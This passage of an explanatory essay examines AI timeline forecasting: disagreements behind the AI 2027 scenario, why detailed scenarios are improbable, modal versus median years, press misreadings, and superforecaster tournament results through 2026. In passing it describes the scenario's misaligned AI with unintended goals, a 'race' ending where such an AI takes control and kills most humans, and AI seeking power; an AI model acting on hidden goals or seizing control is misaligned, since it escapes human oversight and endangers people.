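FutureSearch's forecasters had little chance to use the skill that tournaments measure, because no past cases gave them a base rate for the gap between a benchmark and an engineer's job. Lifland and Jurkovic described each gap as a measurable milestone, so the estimates could in principle be scored, but they noted that nobody had yet built the benchmarks needed to do so. FutureSearch's ranges were very wide. Its 80% interval for the time needed to close the gap on working without feedback ran from under two months to nearly five years.

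The forecasters also adopted much of the structure they might have challenged. They used the second method, which Schwarz called clever, and the same date range for RE-Bench saturation as Lifland. The figures for individual gaps combined only two people's judgments, and the overall forecast combined three. The code error remained after both their involvement and Lifland's May revision. Disagreement over inputs is useful, but it can't reveal an error in the calculation that all the forecasters use.

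Lifland and FutureSearch used the same method and the same starting range, but Lifland's inputs gave 2028 and FutureSearch's gave 2032, which shows how much the date depends on judgment. Giving the two dates separately, instead of pooling them into one, lets readers see which assumptions make the difference and decide whose reasons are better.

In December 2025 Lifland found a mistake in his reasoning about the cost and speed gap, which he had estimated at 6.9 months. Worked out correctly, his two sources of data implied about 9 months and 22 months, and FutureSearch's estimate of 13.5 months lies between them. This suggests that FutureSearch's caution about this gap had some basis, though it doesn't show that FutureSearch was right about the date. FutureSearch has since pointed out that the other forecasters' medians moved toward its own during 2025, before faster growth in time horizons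 prompted another update in April 2026.

### Whether readers saw the disagreement

The timeline forecast displayed FutureSearch's disagreement prominently. The graph at the top showed FutureSearch's curve beside the other two, and the summary table gave its median of 2033. In December the AI Futures Project added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which the original had not stated so plainly. The team suggested that showing three very different curves had already conveyed this to some extent.

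People who read only the story saw much less of this disagreement. In its first footnote, quoted in a discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the team wrote that its members disagreed somewhat about timing and that "our median AGI arrival date is somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts". The footnote linked to the forecast for details but mentioned neither FutureSearch nor 2033, and "somewhat longer" understates a six-year difference. The chart beside the story showed one rising curve. FutureSearch published its objections on its own website, where readers of the story had no particular reason to look.

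A commenter in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that the scenario's title contradicted median forecasts of 2028, 2030 and 2033. The reply was that the FutureSearch forecasters with the 2033 median were not authors of the scenario, though neither was Jurkovic.

The published forecast leaves out some of FutureSearch's reasons. Under "other gaps", where FutureSearch had added ten months, the text largely repeats its explanation of feedback loops, almost word for word. Schwarz's concern about how teams of agents would communicate appears only in his separate post.

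## What a detailed scenario claims, and how readers took "2027"

Lifland's forecast of 2030 and FutureSearch's of 2033 were for a single event, the arrival of a superhuman coder. *AI 2027* describes hundreds of events in order, and the AI Futures Project said its goal was "predictive accuracy". Nobody on the team believed all of those events would happen. To judge the scenario, a reader has to work out which parts the team was asserting and how strongly.

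### Why detail lowers the odds

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. For a chain of events, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

P(all *n* steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step *n*, given all the earlier steps).

If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If each step is 95% likely, the probability is about 60% for ten steps and 8% for fifty.

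Most people find a scenario more likely when it has more detail. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, they described a woman named Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, then asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more likely than the first because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

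Another of their experiments is closer to scenario writing. In 1982, they asked 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that this suspension would happen. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

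*AI 2027* supplies many reasons of this kind. China steals an AI model, so the American lead shrinks, so a committee votes to keep using a system it has reason to distrust. Each event makes the next one more likely, but a reader who finds every step convincing can easily forget to multiply the probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman found that the error became much less common when they asked about numbers of people instead of percentages. A reader of a scenario can likewise ask in how many of 100 possible futures the whole sequence would occur.

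Every fully specified future is improbable, including the one that will happen, so the multiplication is not an objection to *AI 2027* in particular. A story in which investors lose patience in 2026 and AI stalls for a decade, with as many names, dates and votes, would also have a probability close to zero. It is fairer to compare stories with the same amount of detail, or to judge only the broad claims. For example, the chance that AI will far surpass people at all cognitive work by 2030 doesn't depend on whether a spy steals anything in February 2027.

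Lifland told Filan that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give people something to examine, even when each is unlikely. The team tried to write what they thought most likely on the main points, which he listed as timing, whether the AI shares human goals, and how far governments get involved. They then filled in details they knew were improbable.

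Agent-4's goals show both levels. AI 2027 claims that under the story's conditions the AI would probably end up with goals its makers hadn't intended, but Lifland gave the particular goals in the story only a 10% or 20% chance. A critic could contradict the broader claim by showing that such an AI would probably be trustworthy, but not just by showing that those particular goals are unlikely.

Even if everything else in the "race" ending happened, its authors thought the last step, the deaths of nearly all humans, was only roughly 50% likely. Many readers nevertheless took it to be the scenario's main prediction. Lifland told Filan that he puts the chance that a misaligned AI in control of the world would kill everyone below 50%, and that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. He argued that keeping people alive would take very little of such an AI's resources.

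On this view, a scenario is one sample from a distribution of possible futures, like a single run of a weather model. One run shows how a storm could develop from today's conditions, but forecasters need many runs to say how likely the storm is. A single sample can hardly be wrong, though the AI Futures Project hoped that concrete predictions would "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right". Defenders of the scenario can call the same part of the story a detail if it fails and a main claim if it comes true. Preventing this requires saying beforehand which claims matter and how likely each one is. The AI Futures Project did this for the superhuman coder, but it published no probability for most events in the story.

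### Why the likeliest story is too calm

Even if a writer chose the most likely event at every step, the scenario would describe a very unusual future.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, independently of the day before. Each day is more likely to be dry than wet, so the single most likely sequence for a 30-day month is no rain at all. Even so, the chance of a completely dry month is only about 1 in 44,000. Any particular sequence with nine wet days on specified dates is about 2,000 times less likely than that, but there are more than 14 million such sequences, so a month with nine wet days is far more likely than a dry one. To describe a typical month, it is better to decide how many wet days it has before choosing their dates.

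The same thing happens with upheavals such as Lifland's 3%-a-month event. A writer deciding month by month will leave it out all 24 times, though it is 52% likely to happen at least once in those two years. Dividing upheavals into kinds makes them even easier to omit. If there are ten kinds, each with a 0.3% chance per month, each has only a 7% chance over the two years, so a writer who considers a war, a market crash, a new law and so on one at a time will reject them all.

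AI 2027 partly avoided this. It judged that some technical breakthroughs would probably come before the superhuman coder, then picked two that seemed plausible.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could destroy humanity, published *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a personal essay that calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". The essay lists tariffs on chips, a war over Taiwan and a criminal chief executive as examples of what might intervene. It adds that surprises do not cancel out, because a lucky breakthrough can save only so much time, while a war or a strict law can cause years of delay. People who plan building work or software step by step finish late for the same reason.

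Suppose a project has five stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking 3 months, a 25% chance of taking 6 months, and a 15% chance of taking 18 months. A scenario that gives each stage its most likely length ends after 15 months. The chance of finishing in 15 months is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The median completion time is 30 months, twice as long as in the scenario.

This argument applies more to the pace of events within *AI 2027* than to the year in its title, because Kokotajlo did not get that year by adding up stages.

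### Why there are two endings

After finishing the race ending, the AI Futures Project went back to the committee's vote and wrote the slowdown ending by assuming that people stay in control and asking how that would most likely happen. The group warns that this ending is not a recommendation.

Lifland told Filan that the team added a second ending to show which decisions separate a good outcome from a bad one. They also worried that a single ending would make them look more certain of disaster than they were, and they hoped that two would appeal to more people.

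The published version of the second ending depends on the safer kind of AI happening to work after a delay of only a few months, with no time to make sure. The authors also tried to write an ending that would still turn out well if making AI safe took much longer. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because it required more cooperation between governments than they could believe in. The attempt taught them something useful about their own beliefs. If they had only written down a probability of success, they might not have noticed how much of it depended on the technical problem being easy.

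The authors considered the race ending more plausible than the slowdown, but presenting the two side by side can unintentionally suggest even odds. The MIRI essay goes further and says the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles", though it also says an exercise in hope has value. The two endings show the authors' uncertainty about whether people keep control of AI, but not about when it arrives. They split only after the leak of October 2027, when OpenBrain has already had a superhuman coder for seven months.

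### The most likely year and the median year

In a symmetrical distribution, the modal (most likely) year and the median year are the same. In forecasts of AGI the median is usually later, as in this invented example from the point of view of early 2025:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
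| 2029 | 11% | 51% |
| 2030 | 8% | 59% |
| 2031–2040 | 24% | 83% |
| After 2040, or never | 17% | 100% |

The modal year is 2027 and the median year is 2029. A forecaster with these beliefs can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving an 82% chance that AGI arrives in some other year and a 74% chance that it does not arrive by the end of 2027.

The distribution has this shape because AGI can come only a little earlier than expected but could come much later. Lifland told Filan that the expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff stretches the distribution further toward later dates, because each year would then bring less progress than the years before it.

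*AI 2027* was less unusual than its title suggested, because other forecasts had the same shape. The MIRI essay points out that the forecasts on Metaculus and on Manifold, a prediction market, peaked around the end of 2027 but had a median of 2031.

Medians can also mislead a writer who turns them into a story. In the interview with Filan, Lifland gave a median of about 2032 for an AI that fully automates coding and about 2035 for one that beats top experts at almost every cognitive task. The two dates are three years apart, but his median for the time between the two events was only about 15 months. When two uncertain lengths of time both have long tails, the median of their sum is usually greater than the sum of their medians. A story that places each milestone at its median date would therefore show a slower takeoff than Lifland expected. Giving each stage its most likely length instead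 would tend to make the whole story too fast.

### How the press and other readers took the date

*AI 2027* has a date in its title that its authors knew some people would misread. On 22 November 2025 they added a note to the introduction saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 had been their modal year, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". Until then, this information was in a footnote.

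At the end of December the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model with later dates, and several newspapers reported it as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian story, begins by saying that Kokotajlo "has rolled back his timeline for AI doom". *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), in the business magazine Inc., went furthest, saying that he had "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the scenario, April 2027 is the month after OpenBrain gets its superhuman coder. People die in large numbers only in 2030 in one ending, and they survive in the other.

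The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists three kinds of error:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old modal year with a date that the new model produced when every input was set to its median.
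- The same four papers attributed that date to Kokotajlo, though the inputs were Lifland's.

The articles therefore compared 2027 with 2034, the new model's date for superintelligence, as if one person had moved one forecast by seven years. Comparing each person's forecasts for the same event shows a much smaller change. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the beginning of 2035.

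Some of the articles were more accurate than their headlines. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* describes 2027 as the "most likely year" and quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published. According to a long summary in Romanian, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, the Guardian's story also called 2027 a "most likely" estimate and mentioned that other members of the team expected later dates. Both papers had the necessary facts but subtracted one kind of date from another, an easy mistake for anyone who hasn't had the difference explained.

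The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame, admitting that it had not displayed its old medians or its new modal year very prominently. The website for the new model had opened with Lifland's numbers, and although they were labeled as his, journalists assumed they belonged to the better-known Kokotajlo. The team changed the page to show Kokotajlo's numbers. It also wrote to each publication, but only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any error.

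By July 2026 the note in the introduction seems to have had some effect. The Austrian trade magazine *Industriemagazin* reported in *AI 2027: Das düstere Szenario vom Kontrollverlust der KI-Labore* that 2027 had been the most likely single year and that the scenario authors' medians were later.

Critics had blamed the title from the beginning. The critic in *Comments on AI 2027* who objected that it contradicted the team's medians also argued that, by the team's own estimates, the warning would probably look false just before people needed it. One author replied that everyone on the team had a modal year of about 2027 and gave at least a 20% chance of a superhuman coder by then, with Kokotajlo giving nearly 50%. But the author sympathised with the worry about credibility and said that perhaps they should have set the story later. The author also pointed to the many caveats in the text, which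 a popular YouTuber had joked about. The critic then explained that the complaint was about the precision of highlighting a single story about a single year.

A 20% chance of something this dangerous within three years is worth a warning. People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. But the title "AI 2027" gives a year and no probability, and people repeat titles without the caveats in the text, so it was natural for readers to take it as a prediction about 2027.

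Lifland now calls the name a "contributing factor" in why people paid more attention to the date than the team had anticipated. He told Filan that some readers fixed on 2027 exactly or were annoyed to learn that it was not the team's median. He still thinks the overall effect was good, since many people came to believe that advanced AI could arrive soon. The MIRI essay had predicted that readers would look back on the scenario as too fast, because some unlikely event missing from the scenario would cause a delay. The essay's writers wished that the team had made the same prediction more visibly themselves.

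### Joining stories to probabilities

Readers were confused about 2027 partly because the story and the probabilities were in different places. Researchers who work with Tetlock have tried two ways of connecting them more closely.

In the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, Scoblic, whose dispute with Samotsvety concerned nuclear risk, and Tetlock described a way to combine scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. New America's *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) summarises the article as an attempt to reconcile the two approaches, which are often thought to be opposed. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) quotes their view that scenarios often give "too panoramic a view of the future to be useful", while forecasts give too narrow a view. They propose starting with several contrasting scenarios and writing a cluster of short-term questions for each, chosen so that the answers will depend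 on which future is approaching. Skilled forecasters would then estimate probabilities for the answers.

Suppose there are only two scenarios, fast and slow, and some event next year is 80% likely in the fast one and 40% likely in the slow one. If the event happens, the odds of the fast scenario double. Three such events would raise them from 1:1 to 8:1, or from 50% to 89%. This assumes the events are independent within each scenario. If all three reflect the same investment boom, they count for little more than one event, and one event alone would raise the probability only to 67%.

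The method can provide information even before anything happens. If good forecasters give the event a 70% chance, and *p* is the probability of the fast scenario, then

0.8*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.7,

so *p* is 75%. In this way, skill on one-year questions can contribute to an estimate about a much longer period. But the 80% and the 40% are also judgments, about how the world would look on the way to a future nobody has seen, and no tournament has tested anyone's ability to make them. Real futures also don't divide neatly into two.

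The method works only if the scenarios' early predictions differ. For 2025 and 2026, *AI 2027* relies heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, better algorithms and benchmark scores. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2035 could extend the same trends through 2026. If an event is about equally likely on both views, seeing it happen gives almost no reason to prefer either. Questions would be more useful if they covered things on which the two views differ, such as how much AI is already speeding up AI research.

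The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, has tested a different approach that starts from one distant outcome and works backwards. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled generalist forecasters for *Conditional Trees*. The outcome, as set out in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The interviewers asked which earlier events would most change each person's estimate, then what would change it further if those events happened, building a branching tree of questions. They collected 75 questions. One was whether revenue from deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would double every two years from 2023 to 2030. Another was whether anyone would shut down an AI system before 2050 because it had sought power.

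Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of the distant catastrophe at 1%. Event A has a 10% chance of happening, and the forecaster would raise the estimate to 5.5% if it happened and lower it to 0.5% if it didn't. Event B has a 50% chance and would move the estimate only to 1.1% or 0.9%. The average is still 1% in both cases, but learning about A would reduce the forecaster's expected Brier score on the catastrophe question by 2.3%, compared with 0.01% for B. A question about A is therefore much more informative, though B might well attract more interest on a forecasting site because its outcome is so uncertain.

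McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters for conditional forecasts of this kind, both on questions from the trees and on the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. By the researchers' measure, the average tree question that would resolve by 2030 was nine times as informative as the average popular one. This is good evidence that interviewing experts produces better questions than choosing popular ones. But it comes from only eight people, and the measure is based on how much they expected to change their minds, which may differ from how much they should. And since the popular questions gave them very little information about the distant outcome, nine times as much could still be a small amount.

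*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a related study by the institute, brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical of the danger. It found that the two groups would learn most from different questions. The worried group's best questions were mostly about research on making AI safe, and the sceptics' were about lethal new technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. People argue constantly about AI's near-term economic effects and many kinds of technical progress, but these would have changed few minds in either group. Much of the early part of *AI 2027* is about these topics, so sceptics could see that part come true and still doubt the ending.

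## How superforecasters did on AI questions that came due, 2022–2026

The Forecasting Research Institute first brought worried and sceptical forecasters together in 2022, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers, according to Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. A few of the institute's other posts swap the two figures. Many of the questions run to 2050 or 2100, but 38 had come due by mid-2025, including several about AI.

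### Four months of argument

The tournament had four stages, which Hadshar (2023) describes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* as a way of refining forecasts through teamwork. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in teams that mixed the two, and finally after reading another team's arguments. Each team wrote up its reasons, and the institute gave prizes for good ones.

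The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. Mostly they couldn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and a later post by Hadshar give these median probabilities for events by 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
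| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Here, a catastrophe means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive. The two groups differed most about AI, and the timing of AI explains only a little of the difference. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' median was six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

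*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of embarrassing feedback. Participants gave more ordinary explanations in comments on the institute's announcement. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the argument in the meantime. Teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames".

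Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes him as saying he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, even among the experts he met. The experts who took part were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

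The smallest probabilities may depend heavily on how the organisers asked for them. In a public survey connected with the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already thought about the subject.

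### Paying for answers that nobody can check

A Brier score can be calculated only once the outcome is known, and nobody will know for decades whether AI has caused a catastrophe by 2100. The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the institute scored them on how close those predictions came.

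In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a simpler version that divides good forecasters into two groups and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who imagined a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick.

Rewarding people for matching a panel of superforecasters did well in a test on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 members of the public forecast ten quantities, including oil prices and Covid-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed to match the panel, and a control group could win only by lottery. The two competing groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and both groups beat the control group. On a second measure, which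 scored each person's full range of estimates, the group matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

But the superforecasters in the experiment were competing for prizes that depended on what happened, so anyone trying to match their answers was indirectly trying to predict what would happen. On a question about 2100, neither group's answers are tied to the outcome in this way.

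Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. Zero takes no work, 100 million takes a quick search, and 500 million takes serious modelling. If all three say zero, they all win, and none can gain by switching alone to a better answer. The same is true if they all say 100 million. The careful answer is the only stable one if all three know that at least one of them will do the work and expect careful work to lead to the same number.

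That last condition is hard to meet for AI, because people who have studied the subject closely still disagree enormously. The method's effect on them depends on how much they want to match other people. Let *t* be a forecaster's honest estimate, *m* her guess at the others' average, and α and π the weights she gives to being right and to matching them. Her best report is

*f* = (α*t* + π*m*)/(α + π).

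If she has no reason to think the others see the matter differently, *m* equals *t* and she reports her honest view. Karger and colleagues analyse this case. Now suppose she puts the risk at 10%, expects the others to say 0.4% and gives matching them three times as much weight as being right. Her best report is then 2.8%.

Private knowledge raises a similar problem, because a forecaster loses money if she uses something the other group has missed. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams miss very little. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a useful article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This reply works well for facts but less well for arguments, since all 50 people can read the same argument and reject it.

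The XPT asked people for their own forecasts separately, so they could be honest without losing points, but this meant that the score measured only how well they knew other people's opinions. Before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had recommended treating such measures as "imperfect proxies" for accuracy and trusting them only where they also helped to predict real outcomes.

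People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. People who understand others well may also judge risks well, but Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, not at predicting experts. Superforecasters form a fairly small social group and often discuss forecasts together.

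Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, which would have lowered their reciprocal scores whether or not they were right about AI.

### 2060, 2046 and 2041

The median superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060 and the median expert in 2046, while Samotsvety's members gave dates averaging 2041 three months later. These dates refer to different things. The XPT asked about a single system that could do all of the following:

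- pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it
- answer questions well in many expert fields
- solve programming problems of the kind employers set in interviews
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play

Samotsvety's definition required only passing a Turing test, though a harder one, against very knowledgeable people who could consult experts. Neither group used a Metaculus definition that includes robotics, although *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists both as using one.

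Both groups answered one question that defined AGI in the same way, as a cheap and full substitute for human labour or something equally transformative. In September 2022, Samotsvety gave it a 32% chance within 20 years. The XPT's superforecasters gave it 13% by 2070, which allowed 28 more years. The two groups, both with good records on short-term questions, disagreed even more than the dates 2060 and 2041 suggest.

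The XPT dates also come from a small group of at most 34 superforecasters and nine AI specialists. During the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates fell by 38%, while the AI specialists' spread grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have converged because they were approaching the right answer or just because they found one another persuasive.

Superforecasters are usually careful with probabilities, but they seem to have been unsure what they believed here. Their answers also depended on the wording. In the survey after the tournament, about 26% of them gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within the next 50 years. They put the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year at 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, although the second number should be at least as high as the first because the later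 deadline includes the earlier period.

### What happened on the 2022 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups on the 38 questions that had resolved. Four of them concerned what AI could do. Three were about benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems in mathematics; MMLU, multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, questions about long passages of text. The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The two groups had given these probabilities to the results that occurred:

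| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the chance a forecaster gave to AI doing at least as well as it did, a well-calibrated forecaster should average about 50% over many questions, not close to 100%, because progress will sometimes be faster than they expect and sometimes slower. Both groups averaged well below 50%, and the superforecasters did worse than the other group on every question.

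Other forecasts failed much sooner. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million. By July 2023, Astral Codex Ten had cited a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. That May, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute had asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most did not.

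Over all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on some technologies that advanced slowly. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

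The institute also compared individual forecasters with two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individuals in both groups did not beat either rule, though they did far better than educated members of the public. Such rules do well on slow-moving quantities and unlikely events that don't happen, and many of the questions were of these kinds. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to suggest a small advantage over the no-change rule but not over the trend rule.

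### Short-range accuracy and long-range fear

The institute used the tournament to test whether people who forecast the near future more accurately hold particular views about long-term risks. It ranked participants by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. For every risk, the correlation between accuracy and estimate was close to zero and not statistically significant.

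The XPT therefore doesn't help anyone who hoped to settle the argument about AI by following the best short-range forecasters. It also doesn't show that short-range skill is useless over long periods, since nobody can score the long-range forecasts yet. The near-term questions were unlikely to separate the two camps. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term.

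A different group produced a similar result three years later. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited people to forecast what AI would do in 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Few of the 421 respondents were superforecasters, and most came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

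| Measure | At the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
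| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

(The first, second and fifth starting figures include OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024. AI Digest updated the reference figures only several weeks after opening the survey, so some people worked from lower ones.)

The forecasters were nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too optimistic on SWE-bench Verified and too cautious on the other two benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half. Many expected it to double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. The starting figure was also out of date, but even tripling the true figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion.

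AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act without human control and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone by.

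People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. As Epoch AI notes, a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think the scores have little to do with replacing human workers.

### From 2025 to late 2026

In summer 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes monthly surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. The panel includes about 60 superforecasters, and the institute plans to run it for three years.

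The gap between superforecasters' and experts' forecasts had mostly closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the two groups seldom differed much in the first three rounds, and where they did, the experts usually expected more progress. The experts expected much less progress than the leaders of AI companies did. The smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that the superforecasters had become more accurate, since the experts also underestimated progress.

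One LEAP question asked panelists what share of the panel would later say that AI had progressed slowly, moderately or rapidly. The institute's first report mistakenly treated the answers as probabilities of slow, moderate or rapid progress. Suppose a panelist is sure that progress will be moderate but expects a fifth of the others to call it rapid. That panelist should answer 20% for rapid progress, despite giving it no chance of happening. The institute revised the report after readers objected, and titotal, the critic of AI 2027's timeline model, published a full explanation of the error.

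Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared its forecasts, and some from elsewhere, with what had happened. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less.

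Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The companies had passed $100 billion by July. The forecast had already implied rapid growth, since $90 billion is about three times the combined figure for the two companies and xAI at the end of 2025.

Most forecasters expected AI's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April of that year. GPT-5's had been 26 minutes in August 2025. Doubling every six months from then, close to the long-run rate, would have brought it to three hours by the end of 2026, but it doubled about every three months.

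The panel was less accurate on one coding test. Todd forecast that the best AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecasts of both experts and superforecasters, yet AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the top quarter of superforecasters did better, predicting at least 60% on the test's hard problems by 2030, though even that pace now looks too slow.

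AI advanced faster in mathematics than almost everyone expected. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar reward. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem that hard around 2054. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Todd gave this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems, with a computer-checked proof.

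The LEAP experts correctly thought a solution more likely than not, but they can't have expected it so soon. If the chance is the same every year, 60% over fifteen years works out at about 6% a year. A forecast on a question with a distant deadline scores the same whether the event happens in the first year or the last, so a good score can hide a large mistake about timing.

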